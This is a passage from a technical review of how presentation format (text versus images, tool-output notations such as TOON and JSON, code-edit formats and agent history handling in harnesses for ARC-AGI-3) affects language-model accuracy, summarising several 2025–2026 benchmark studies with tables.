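| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 39.6 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 55.1 |

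Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63 points lower when the problems were given as images instead of text. It could read the images, since it did as well working from its own transcripts of them as it did on the original text. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9 percent with everything in the image and 4.5 percent when the instruction was moved into text. Unreadable images can't explain that drop either, because the model did better when it had more to read from the image.

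The models may have done worse on images because they wrote out less of their reasoning. Across the benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 618 characters in response to text and 32 in response to images. Pixtral's average fell from 115 to 23. In one problem, a hiker has covered 6 miles of a 12-mile trail in two hours and wants to average 4 miles per hour overall. Given the problem as text, Qwen3-VL-8B worked out that one hour remained for the other 6 miles and correctly answered 6 miles per hour. Given the image, it wrote only "12".

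Sun and colleagues conclude that images often suppress step-by-step reasoning, and that this causes most of the gap. When a model answers a question about an image wrongly, it may therefore have read the image correctly but not reasoned through the problem.

They also classified 4,195 errors. Calculation errors made up 11.1 percent of the errors on text and 16.7 percent of those on images, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors barely changed. The rise in calculation errors fits their explanation, since written steps help a model catch arithmetic mistakes. The nearly constant share of reasoning errors is weaker evidence that reasoning was unharmed, because the same share of a larger number of errors still means more reasoning errors.

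### Training on the model's own reasoning

The strongest evidence comes from an attempt to fix the problem. Sun and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B solve about 7,000 GSM8K training problems as text and kept the solutions that reached the right answer. They then trained the model to produce each solution from an image of its problem, without changing the vision encoder.

Accuracy on images rose from 30.71 to 92.72 percent. Accuracy on text rose only from 93.56 to 94.09 percent, so extra practice at mathematics explains little of the gain on images. The fixed vision encoder must already have supplied enough detail to solve nearly all the problems.

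Training only the vision encoder also raised the score on images, though by less, to 85.29 percent. The experiment therefore doesn't show which part of the model caused the original failure. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that there may be several causes.

The training also improved results on other tests. After InternVL3-8B trained on GSM8K, its MMLU score rose from 33.9 to 68.0 percent on images and from 59.8 to 75.2 percent on text, so some of this model's benefit was not specific to images. *Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning* reports a related result with tables and grids. Training models to convert an image into text before solving the problem helped them with harder image problems, and they could later skip the written conversion.

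### Real pages and plain renderings

Gaps were often smaller on real documents, and sometimes they reversed. All five models tested on QASPER did better with images of the papers' pages than with text. GPT-5.2 scored 77.3 percent with the images and 51.9 percent with the text. On a SQuAD test of only 100 questions, switching from text to screenshots lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 95.0 to 85.5 percent but raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 80.0 to 83.5 percent.

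Sun and colleagues suggest that real pages, unlike plain black text on a white canvas, resemble the documents in the models' training data. That explains only part of the QASPER result. GPT-5.2 still scored between 70 and 71 percent when given the papers' text as plain images, so the realistic look added only 6 or 7 of the 25 points. Something about the long text version seems to have lowered the model's score.

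The appearance of the text also affected accuracy. Changing only the font shifted accuracy by up to 47 points, and a handwriting font lowered it the most. On AI2-ARC, most models stayed accurate at half the original resolution, but their accuracy fell quickly below that. A benchmark that turns text into images in a single style may therefore mostly measure how well a model reads that style.

### One question in three forms

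*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) introduces REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests), a benchmark that measures whether a model gives the same answer when a question is presented as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. The questions come from MMLU, AI2-ARC, a variant of GSM8K called GSM-Symbolic, and 150 new algebra puzzles.

The models also had to transcribe each image. The main results count only questions whose letters and digits a model transcribed perfectly, so that misreading cannot explain the differences. The consistency score is the share of those questions that get the same answer in all three forms. A second score starts from the questions a model solved in at least one form, and gives the share it failed to solve in all three. These are seven of the 15 models:

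| Model | Same answer in all forms, % | Solved in some forms only, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7 | 8.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3 | 40.3 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 82.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6 | 98.0 |

As with code, average accuracy doesn't show much of the change in the model's answers. On the algebra puzzles, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3 percent with text, 61.3 with the mixture and 62.0 with images. But it gave the same answer in all three forms on only 39.3 percent of the puzzles, and it solved 83.3 percent in at least one form.

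As in the code tests, some of this disagreement may come from making any change to the input, and REST has no control, such as a reworded text question, to test for that. Van Sprang and colleagues also turned the built-in reasoning of the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models off or down to its minimum. Current models with full reasoning may give consistent answers more often.

REST helps check Sun and colleagues' explanation because it prompts models to reason step by step for every form of input. If skipped steps caused the whole gap between text and images, these prompts should have closed it. Most models still did better with text, and GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 percent on MMLU as text and 77.0 percent as images. However, prompting for steps doesn't ensure that models reason as carefully from images as from text.

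Asking the model to show its working may matter for text too. In their sample prompts, Sun and colleagues specify how to mark the final answer but don't ask for working. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 19.5 percent on GSM8K as text in their test. In REST, it scored 84.4 percent on GSM-Symbolic as text and 82.1 percent as images. The problems are not identical, but they are similar enough to suggest that the prompt caused much of the gap.

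The two studies appear to disagree about fonts. In the REST study, van Sprang and colleagues showed models 1,085 MMLU questions, each in ten visual styles, and found that most models' accuracy varied by less than two points between fonts. Sun and colleagues attribute the conflict to their own focus on accuracy rather than consistency, but the REST study measured accuracy too. The results more likely differ because the REST study left out misread questions and used more legible fonts. The font seems to have affected Claude Haiku 4.5's reading much more than its reasoning. The model scored 82.7 percent with DejaVu Sans and 76.3 percent with Courier New across all questions, but 84.3 and 83.2 percent on the questions it transcribed correctly.

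Van Sprang and colleagues also report that models often do better on coloured text, especially red or yellow, than on black. But each colour appeared on a different sixth of the questions, while black appeared on all of them, so the questions shown in red may have been easier.

The supplement to *Same Content, Different Answers* extends the test to chess positions, with yes-or-no questions such as whether the white bishop can capture a pawn. GPT-5-mini answered 96.4 percent correctly from a written list of pieces, 94.0 percent from a flat diagram and 61.5 percent from a photograph of the board. Guessing would score about 50 percent. How an image shows the board can therefore matter more than whether the input is text or an image.

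### Small targets on large screens

Agents that operate a computer from screenshots must read the screen and also return the coordinates of the button or field to click. *GUI-Libra* (2026) describes two standard tests of this skill. ScreenSpot-V2 has 1,269 tasks, mostly on screens smaller than 2560 by 1440 pixels, and ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,555 tasks on screens of up to 5120 by 2880. A click counts as correct if it lands inside the target's box.

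If software shrinks a screenshot from 5,120 to 1,280 pixels wide, letters 12 pixels high become 3 pixels high, and an icon 54 pixels wide shrinks to about the width of one patch. The software must also scale the model's click coordinates back up, so a 2-pixel error in the small image becomes an 8-pixel error on the real screen.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleDiag*, found that accuracy drops much more for icons than for text on demanding screens. Qwen3-VL-8B hit 98.1 percent of text targets on ScreenSpot-V2 and 69.8 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 87.4 and 20.0 percent of icons. The two tests differ in programs and tasks as well as resolution, so resolution is not the only possible cause.

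To isolate the effect of size, Liu and colleagues cropped each screenshot around its target. A suitable crop corrected 24.1 percent of the errors that models made on the full screen and turned only 1.3 percent of the correct clicks into errors. Accuracy peaked when the crop kept between 6 and 25 percent of the screen, and fell with smaller crops because they removed useful surroundings.

Modest enlargement usually fixed the errors. When the model missed a target on the full screen but hit it in a crop, the target filled a median of 0.32 percent of the first successful crop. The 54-pixel icon fills about 0.02 percent of a 5120 by 2880 screen and 0.32 percent of a crop a quarter as wide and a quarter as high. Cropping generally made the model less accurate on targets that already filled more than 2 percent of the screen.

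These crops were positioned using the correct answer, and most targets fell near the middle, where a model might hit them without having located them. In real use, an agent has to find the right region first. *RankGround* (2026) uses a small model to choose the most promising crop, and *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026) takes a second, closer look only when the predicted target is small. In Liu and colleagues' tests, repeating the prediction helped less. Eight attempts often included a correct click when the model's single best guess had missed, but choosing the most central of the eight points hardly changed accuracy.

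Changes to the display can cause errors even when the screenshot reaches the model intact. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) reports that a 70 percent zoom lowers the accuracy of models that score over 85 percent on standard tests. An icon's position also matters. In *ScreenHaystack*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed the same icons at 1,600 positions on ten screenshots, and all five models they tested had "blind zones" where accuracy dropped. The zones differed from model to model. Qwen3-VL-32B had a weak band near the middle of the screen, while the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B had only scattered weak spots.

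The researchers then shifted real ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots so that whatever left one side reappeared on the other. Accuracy fell by an average of 17.6 points when the shift moved targets into a blind zone, and rose by 8.1 points when it moved them out. Shifts that didn't move targets across a zone's border changed accuracy by less than a point, so the shift itself did little harm.

Patch edges don't consistently explain the zones. Qwen3-VL merges its patches into squares 32 pixels wide. The 8B model hit 49.0 percent of targets near the edges of these squares and 54.1 percent of those farther away, while the 32B model did slightly better near the edges, hitting 53.4 percent there and 52.5 percent farther away.

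Gaps in the training data are a more promising explanation. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on artificial examples with no targets in one region of the screen, it scored 77.4 percent on a test that covered the whole screen. Adding examples in the missing region raised this to 94.1 percent. The benefit was much smaller with real training data. Ordinary training raised the model's ScreenSpot-Pro score from 50.3 to 59.5 percent. Adding randomly shifted examples brought it to 60.4 percent, and aiming the extra examples at the blind zones brought it to 61.5 percent.

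## Tool outputs: what agents read between actions

Some tools return screenshots, but most return text, usually in JSON. If an agent misreads a value in that text, its later steps may build on the mistake.

### Three places where data is encoded

Suppose an agent manages a small store and has a tool called "find_parts", which looks up stock. Each use of the tool involves three pieces of structured data:

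1. The tool's description. Anthropic's template gives it in JSON Schema, a standard notation for listing the fields that a piece of JSON may contain and their types.
2. The model's call, with arguments such as the list of parts to look up. Anthropic's template asks for single values as plain text, but lists and objects in JSON.
3. The result that the tool returns.

The model reads a tool's description and results, but it has to write the call. As with tables, a notation that works for reading may be a poor choice for writing.

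In JSON, the result for the parts list might look like this:

```
{"parts": [{"part": "bolt", "code": "0071", "stock": 40},
 {"part": "nut", "code": "0085", "stock": null}]}
```

Here is the same result in TOON (Token-Oriented Object Notation), a compact alternative to JSON designed for language models:

```
parts[2]{part,code,stock}:
  bolt,"0071",40
  nut,"0085",null
```

The first line gives the number of rows and names the fields, so the rows need only values. The TOON version takes 61 characters and the JSON version 107. Unlike CSV, TOON keeps 0071 as text and marks the missing figure, so a program can rebuild the JSON exactly. The row count also lets a program detect when a list has been cut off. *TOON Specification* (Schopplich, 2026) recommends TOON for lists of records with the same fields, but not for deeply nested or irregular data. Socket's *@toon-format/toon* page lists about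 1.2 million downloads a week for the main software package.

A second notation, TRON (Token Reduced Object Notation), is closer to JSON. It names a repeated structure once, as in `class A: part,code,stock`, then writes each record as `A("bolt","0071",40)`.

### Replacing JSON inside an agent

Kutschka and Geiger (2026), in *Notation Matters*, tested TOON and TRON on four tool-use benchmarks. They ran five configurations of open-weight models, including Qwen3-32B both with and without its built-in reasoning. In the first experiment, the tool descriptions and results were in TOON or TRON, but the models wrote their calls in JSON. In the second, the models wrote their calls in TOON or TRON too.

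The largest losses in the first experiment were on BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where a program compares the model's call with a reference call. The last two columns show how total token use changed relative to JSON.

| Model | JSON, % correct | TOON, % correct | TRON, % correct | Tokens, TOON | Tokens, TRON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 88.8 | 52.7 | 82.9 | +8.4% | +4.6% |
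| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 93.0 | 90.2 | 66.3 | +11.6% | +18.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 93.3 | 63.1 | 49.6 | −38.4% | −60.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 82.7 | 51.1 | 42.3 | 0.0% | +1.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 85.5 | 81.5 | 76.9 | +15.8% | +21.1% |

Mistral's accuracy fell from 89 to 53 percent with TOON, although the model only had to read the notation. Qwen3-32B lost 3 points with reasoning on and 30 with it off. Kutschka and Geiger suggest that reasoning lets a model work out an unfamiliar notation before it answers. But reasoning did not prevent a 27-point loss with TRON, and the DeepSeek model lost accuracy with both notations despite reasoning.

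The compact notations also used more tokens than JSON in most of these cases. Each BFCL task lists only a few tools, so TRON's class definitions add more tokens than they save.

On MCPToolBenchPP, which offers up to 32 tools per task, TOON cut token use by 27 to 30 percent. Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points with TOON and 17 with TRON. Kutschka and Geiger suggest that removing brackets and repeated names left less clutter to distract the model. However, Mistral scored only 8.3 percent with JSON, while Qwen and DeepSeek scored around 30, so Mistral may have had a specific problem with the JSON prompt that the other notations avoided. Llama 4 Scout scored zero in all three notations because it did not follow the prompt's instructions for answering.

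Averaged over the four benchmarks, TOON reduced token use by 2 to 18 percent, depending on the model, and TRON reduced it by up to 27 percent. Both maximums came from Qwen3-32B with reasoning off, and they are misleading. More than half of TRON's 27 percent came from BFCL, where the model's accuracy fell by 44 points. TRON increased token use for every other model on that benchmark, so Qwen probably saved tokens by writing less or stopping early rather than through shorter input.

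### How one unreadable call uses up the savings

Results were worse when the models also had to write their calls in the new notation. Every configuration lost at least 4 points of average accuracy with TOON. Accuracy on tasks that required several calls at once fell to nearly zero for most combinations of model and notation. The one large exception was the DeepSeek model on StableToolBench, where accuracy rose from 20.0 percent with JSON to 46.4 percent with TOON. Kutschka and Geiger have no explanation for this.

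Token savings often disappeared as well. If the model makes a mistake in the notation, the software cannot read the call and the tool does not run. The model then has to take another step, and the new reasoning, call and result or error message all add to the input for later steps. Kutschka and Geiger call this a "parsing cascade" and estimate that two or three extra steps can cancel the savings from a whole task.

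The break-even point is easy to calculate. If the new notation saves s tokens per call, a failed call costs c extra tokens and a share p of calls fail, then

average saving per call = s − p × c

If each call saves 20 tokens and each failure adds 1,000, the savings are gone once 2 percent of calls fail. Failures can add more tokens with reasoning models, which may write a long chain of thought at every extra step. On MCP-Universe, which tests agents over many steps, Qwen3-32B with reasoning used 41 percent more tokens with TOON than with JSON, and its success rate fell from 5.7 to 1.1 percent.

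In pilot runs, Kutschka and Geiger told models to write the compact notation inside a labelled field of an otherwise plain-text response, but the models tended to write JSON there instead. So the researchers had to make the whole response a single TOON or TRON document.

They also had to put the tools in ordinary prompt text, because model providers' built-in tool interfaces control how the descriptions are encoded and return calls only as JSON. A developer who uses such an interface can usually choose the notation of the results, but not of the descriptions or calls. Kutschka and Geiger did not test changing the results alone. Their first experiment changed descriptions and results together, so the losses on BFCL may come mainly from the descriptions.

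### Calls that leave no room for reasoning

Even an ordinary JSON call can lower accuracy if the model has to solve the problem while writing the call. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 100 hard math problems and varied how it had to return the answer.

| Form of the answer | % correct | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Free text with reasoning | 60 | 752 |
| Any valid JSON | 51 | 436 |
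| JSON with a long list of required fields | 34 | 852 |
| Forced tool call | 10 | 328 |

When the interface forced a tool call, the model wrote the arguments with no reasoning before them. When the tool was optional, the model used it on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57 percent. The missing reasoning in forced calls resembles the loss with images in the previous section, where Qwen3-VL-8B could read the problems but skipped the working.

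The long JSON form was no shorter than the free text, so missing steps cannot explain that loss. Fan argues that following the format competes with reasoning when a model is near the limit of its ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 percent with either free text or the long JSON form. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered most of the loss when they reasoned first and formatted the answer afterwards. An agent that has to calculate something for a call should therefore be able to do so before it writes the arguments.

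### The same documentation in four formats

McMillan (2026), in *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, found a much smaller effect of format. The study ran 9,649 trials with 11 models. In the main experiment, each model wrote SQL queries for a retail database. Files described its tables in YAML (which shows structure by indentation), Markdown, JSON or TOON. The model could read a file or search it with grep, which returns the lines matching a pattern.

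Average accuracy was 75.4 percent with YAML, 74.9 with Markdown, and 72.3 with both JSON and TOON. The overall difference between formats was not statistically significant (p = 0.484), meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 48 percent of the time. Single models varied more, as these seven show:

| Model | YAML, % | Markdown, % | JSON, % | TOON, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
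| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92 | 86 | 88 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 83 | 85 | 83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84 | 72 | 73 | 75 |
| Kimi K2 | 82 | 71 | 77 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 60 | 72 | 59 | 61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58 | 71 | 51 | 63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 49 | 45 | 48 |

Each percentage comes from one run of 100 questions. If chance flips 20 percent of answers between runs, two runs typically differ by four or five questions, and the best and worst of four runs by six or seven. Chance could explain the spread for Opus but is unlikely to explain Maverick's 20-point spread. Markdown was best for both Llama models and among the worst for Haiku and Kimi, so these differences largely cancel out in the average across models.

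Format also affected how models interpreted ambiguous questions. A question about a customer's state could refer to the home address or the address used for a purchase. With Markdown, 72 percent of models chose one particular reading, compared with 33 percent with YAML. The accuracy scores don't reflect this difference because McMillan accepted any valid interpretation.

Agents used 38 percent more tokens on average with TOON files than with YAML files, even though the TOON files were about 25 percent smaller. McMillan calls this extra token use the "grep tax". Each line of TOON held more text, so each search returned more. Some models also searched for patterns from familiar formats before finding ones that worked. In the worst case, Haiku needed 16 searches with TOON and 3 with YAML for the same question, while Opus never made more than 4 tool calls. The agents had no instructions on searching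 TOON, and a short example might remove much of the extra token use.

### Why both studies can be right

McMillan found no significant overall effect, while Kutschka and Geiger found losses of more than 30 points. The results differ partly because McMillan's p-value pools 11 models whose best format varied, while Kutschka and Geiger's largest losses occurred in particular models on one benchmark.

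Model strength also explains some of the difference. McMillan included leading commercial models of the time, which were the least sensitive to format, while Kutschka and Geiger tested only open-weight models with 17 to 32 billion active parameters. But model strength can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 Scout were in both studies, and in McMillan's tests both did slightly better with TOON than with JSON.

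The task probably matters as well. McMillan changed only the reference files and accepted any database query that returned nearly the right data, which the model could often write in several ways. BFCL requires the model to copy exact function and parameter names from a description into a correctly structured call, so a small misreading can fail the test.

The two studies may have tested different notations. McMillan describes TOON as using keywords such as TABLE, COL and FK, which are not in Schopplich's specification.

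### Reading a long response or writing code to read it

Real tools often return far more than a short list. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, collected JSON responses from six online services, including hotel booking, flight seats and company filings. The average response length for each service was between 24,000 and 74,000 characters. They wrote 1,298 questions and tested 15 models in two ways: the model read the JSON and either answered directly or wrote Python code to extract the answer.

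The JSON was the same both times, so this comparison measures the effect of handing part of the reading to a program. The difference between the methods ranged from 2 to 47 percentage points, and code did better for 12 of the 15 models. Which method worked best also depended on the question:

| Question | GPT-4o, direct / code | Claude Sonnet 4, direct / code | GPT-OSS-120B, direct / code |
|---|---|---|---|
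| Find one value | 91.4 / 72.6 | 94.8 / 65.3 | 30.9 / 78.3 |
| List matching items | 44.4 / 63.7 | 41.9 / 50.0 | 0.0 / 60.4 |
| Combine several items | 46.0 / 74.1 | 59.6 / 72.2 | 58.3 / 88.6 |
| All questions | 65.8 / 70.3 | 70.0 / 62.4 | 28.4 / 75.4 |

GPT-OSS-120B has the 47-point gap, but its zero on list questions probably doesn't mean it couldn't read the lists. The test required an almost exact match, which penalised extra words, and capped responses at 1,000 tokens. Kate and colleagues found that models often added text when they answered directly, but rarely when a program printed the answer. The gaps for GPT-4o and Claude are better evidence about reading, because both models found single values reliably but lost accuracy when they had to go through many records.

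When GPT-4o also had a schema of the response, switching from direct answers to code turned wrong answers into right ones on 18 percent of the questions and did the reverse on 9 percent. Most of the newly wrong answers were on questions that asked for one value, where a program had little to calculate and could look in the wrong field.

Adding the schema raised Claude's score with code from 62.4 to 74.3 percent, and 14 of the 15 models then scored higher with code than with direct answers. But a schema might show only that a price is text, and not that every price begins with "USD", which the code has to remove before comparing numbers. When the full response was too long to include, showing one sample from each list worked better than showing only the schema.

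Many mistakes came from nested data. One tool response described a journey from Munich to Stockholm with a change in Helsinki. When asked where the first flight landed, a model answered Stockholm, the destination of the whole journey. The field name was the same at both levels, and only the nesting showed which airport belonged to which flight.

To test the effect of length and complexity, Kate and colleagues used the known answers to remove irrelevant fields from the tool responses. This cut the responses to about a twelfth of their length and raised accuracy by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model. Tool designers can't know in advance exactly which fields an agent will need, so these gains are an upper limit on what trimming can achieve.

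GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are several generations old, so current models may handle these responses better. But a program still adds up 200 prices more reliably and cheaply than a model reading them one by one.

### What a tool should return

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives similar advice. It reports that formatting tool responses as XML (which, like HTML, puts tags around each piece of data), JSON or Markdown can affect results, but that the best format varies by task and agent. Anthropic gives no figures for this effect and recommends testing the formats on one's own tasks.

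Its more specific advice is mostly about what to return. Replacing long random identifiers with readable names, or even with simple numbers starting at zero, made Claude's retrieval more precise. Anthropic also suggests letting the agent choose between a short and a detailed response. In its example from the messaging service Slack, the short version takes 72 tokens and the detailed one 206. But the short version leaves out identifiers that some later calls need, so an agent may have to call the tool again.

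Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, limits tool responses to 25,000 tokens by default. When a tool cuts a response short, Anthropic recommends adding a note that suggests a narrower search. Without the note, an agent could mistake a partial result for the complete one. Anthropic also recommends error messages that explain how to correct a call. Such messages could shorten the cascade that Kutschka and Geiger observed.

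### Showing files to coding agents

Coding agents have an additional problem, because they need to refer back to the exact place in a file that they want to change. Can Bölük, a security researcher, compared three methods in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026). With replacement, the model copies the old text exactly and supplies the new text. With a patch, it writes the change in a special notation developed by OpenAI. The third method, which Bölük designed, shows a short code beside each line:

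```
1:a3|def total(price, tax):
2:f1|    return price - tax
```

The model can then ask to replace line `2:f1` without copying its contents. The code `f1` is a hash, a value calculated from the line's text. If the file has changed since the agent read it, the hash usually no longer matches and the software rejects the edit.

Bölük inserted small bugs into files from React, a widely used web programming library, and ran 16 models on 180 tasks three times each. Patches were worst for nearly every model, and hashes matched or beat replacement for most. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 6.7 percent with patches and 68.3 percent with hashes. Its main trouble was writing the patch, so the lower score understates its ability to fix simple bugs.

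The hash method changes both what the model reads and what it has to write, so the gain is not due to the file display alone. For Gemini 3 Flash, hashes beat the next best method by only 5 points.

*Hashline vs Replace*, a smaller test by nwyin, found no general advantage for hashes. Three models together solved 50 of 60 Python tasks with replacement and 41 with hashes. In TypeScript they solved 48 of 60 with each method, and in Rust they solved 45 with replacement and 47 with hashes. nwyin suggests that hashes did worse in Python because indentation is part of the language's grammar. With only 20 tasks per model and language, and one attempt at each, these results are weak evidence against Bölük's larger test, but they suggest that his result may not extend to other languages and agent software.

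nwyin also examined 20 edits that failed with replacement. In about 11, the model had invented the text it was supposed to copy. In about eight, it had copied the line numbers along with the code. Those numbers were labels that the software had added to help the model, but the model treated them as part of the file, so the text didn't match. The opposite confusion is also possible, because notations with weak boundaries can lead a reader to take untrusted data for structure, and the proposed repair is to mark the boundaries explicitly.

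This kind of mismatch is easy to build into a tool. In the agent described in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), search results put the file's path and a line number before the matching text. The editing tool accepts only text that matches the file exactly, including spaces and line endings, so the model has to remove the prefix correctly before it can use a search result in an edit.

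Line numbers are not a reliable alternative to copying the text. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026), Cheng, Cao and colleagues found that edits locating each change by line number were far less accurate than rewriting the whole file, even when the model saw a number beside every line. *Diff-XYZ* (2025) reports that replacement often beat formats based on line numbers, and that more verbose line markers made results worse in most settings.

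Quoting the relevant line can also help when a person or program tells the model what to fix. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) found that quoting the line accounted for most of the benefit of attaching comments to specific places in the code. A line number alone had no clear effect, but the scripts in that test had no visible line numbers. Attaching the comment to the wrong line lowered the accuracy of some models by 31 to 71 points.

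Developers have handled these problems differently. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that OpenCode gives GPT models a patch tool and other models a replacement tool. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) shows numbered lines and tries nine increasingly loose ways of matching the old text. Mistral's Vibe switched from approximate to exact matching in 2026. nwyin's test offers some support for that choice, since its approximate matching rules for trailing spaces and variant characters were not used in any of the 114 successful edits and fixed none of the 20 failures.

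## Conversation history: one model, very different scores

A language model keeps no memory between requests. When an agent takes its fiftieth step, the software around the model, called its harness, has to send it the first forty-nine again, whole or shortened. The harness controls what the model sees, what it remembers and how it acts. An agent's history is an ordered list of observations, reasoning, actions and results, so it is structured data too, and the harness has to turn it into a new sequence of tokens at every step.

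A growing history eventually exceeds the model's input limit. The harness can then delete the oldest entries, replace them with a summary, or keep them in a file that the agent can search. It can also keep or omit the model's private reasoning, the text the model writes before it acts, which users normally don't see. In 2026, such choices changed scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark by tens of points.

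### How ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent

ARC-AGI-3 consists of the unexplained games on a 64 by 64 grid described earlier, where one model did far better with a picture than with raw numbers. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report from the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, gives the scoring rules. Each game has several levels, and each level gets its own score. If a fairly efficient person needs h actions to finish a level and the agent needs a, then

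level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

An agent scores 1 percent if it takes 100 actions where the person took 10. Later levels count for more, and the last level of a five-level game has five times the weight of the first. ARC Prize stops the agent once it has taken five times as many actions as the person, at which point finishing the level would earn only 4 percent.

Every move in the game counts as an action, but reasoning doesn't. If an agent no longer has the information about what a button does, it has to press the button again, which lowers its score.

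There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The public games are easier, so scores from different sets are not directly comparable.

### Two settings and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the semi-private games in July 2026. The result puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed.

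ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had searched the recorded games of two earlier models for the points where their reasoning failed. OpenAI examined some of Sol's games in the same way. At first Sol seemed to be at fault, since it spent a long time on each action and made little progress.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the trouble to ARC Prize's harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

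A grid of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the history could hold at most 42 grids under that limit. A person takes about 50 actions to finish one level of a public game, and a single action can return several grids if something moves across the screen. The start of a level could therefore drop out of an agent's history before the agent reaches the end, along with the earlier levels that introduced the controls.

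OpenAI then reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. "Retained reasoning" keeps the private reasoning in the history, and "compaction" summarises the history when it grows too long.

| | Official harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | discarded after each action | kept |
| History that grows too long | oldest messages deleted | summarised |
| Limit | 175,000 characters | 175,000 tokens |
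| Score on the public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Output tokens | six times as many | about a sixth as many |

The two limits are nearly equal in practice, because most of the history consists of grids and OpenAI's tokenizer gives each grid character its own token. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the same games.

Extra output text cannot explain this improvement, because the model wrote much less and still scored almost three times as high. It could have explained part of the improvement when models described puzzle images before solving them. Chance is also unlikely to explain a rise of 25 points, which is equivalent to about six of the 25 games going from zero to a perfect score.

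OpenAI gives a score only for the two settings together, so how much each contributed is unknown. It reports that Sol spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies once it had access to its past reasoning. Compaction then raised the score further and reduced token use.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3 percent with the 30.2 percent that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists that 30.2 percent as the record at the time. But Sol's score comes from the public games, which ARC Prize never uses for its official leaderboard. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the semi-private ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Sol would beat Opus 5 on the same games.

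### What the harness deleted

Most of the earlier cases presented the same content in different notation. In this one, the main difference was how much of the history reached the model. Neither harness sent enough to reconstruct the full history, because a summary loses detail too. But a summary can keep the rules of a game and drop uneventful moves, while deleting by age removes the oldest content regardless of its importance.

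A model can often reconstruct deleted reasoning from the moves still in its history, but this takes more output, which fits the sixfold difference in tokens. If an observation such as a grid is deleted, the model can't reconstruct it that way and may have to repeat the action that produced it.

Deleting old messages does less harm if the agent can store what it has learned elsewhere. "The Duck", a Tufa Labs entry built on the small open model Qwen 3.6 27B, won the first of two mid-competition prizes for ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize, it also continuously removes its oldest messages and keeps only the system prompt and recent history. However, it plays by writing Python in a session that stays open, with the game state in variables. Anything the model saves there can remain available after the message where it first appeared is deleted.

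Another option is to keep the whole history outside the model's input and look up parts of it when needed. Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, does this with a log that records every move, including the bad ones. The research behind it, PRO-LONG, found that retrieving only the relevant parts used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised harnesses with similar scores.

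One of those harnesses, Schema, shows how far a model's score can rise without any change to the model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against the recorded history and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games this way.

Schema supplies a method of play as well as a better memory, so its result is weaker evidence of the effect of history alone. Games that scored below 80 also got a second run at a higher reasoning setting, and the better of the two scores counted.

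### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

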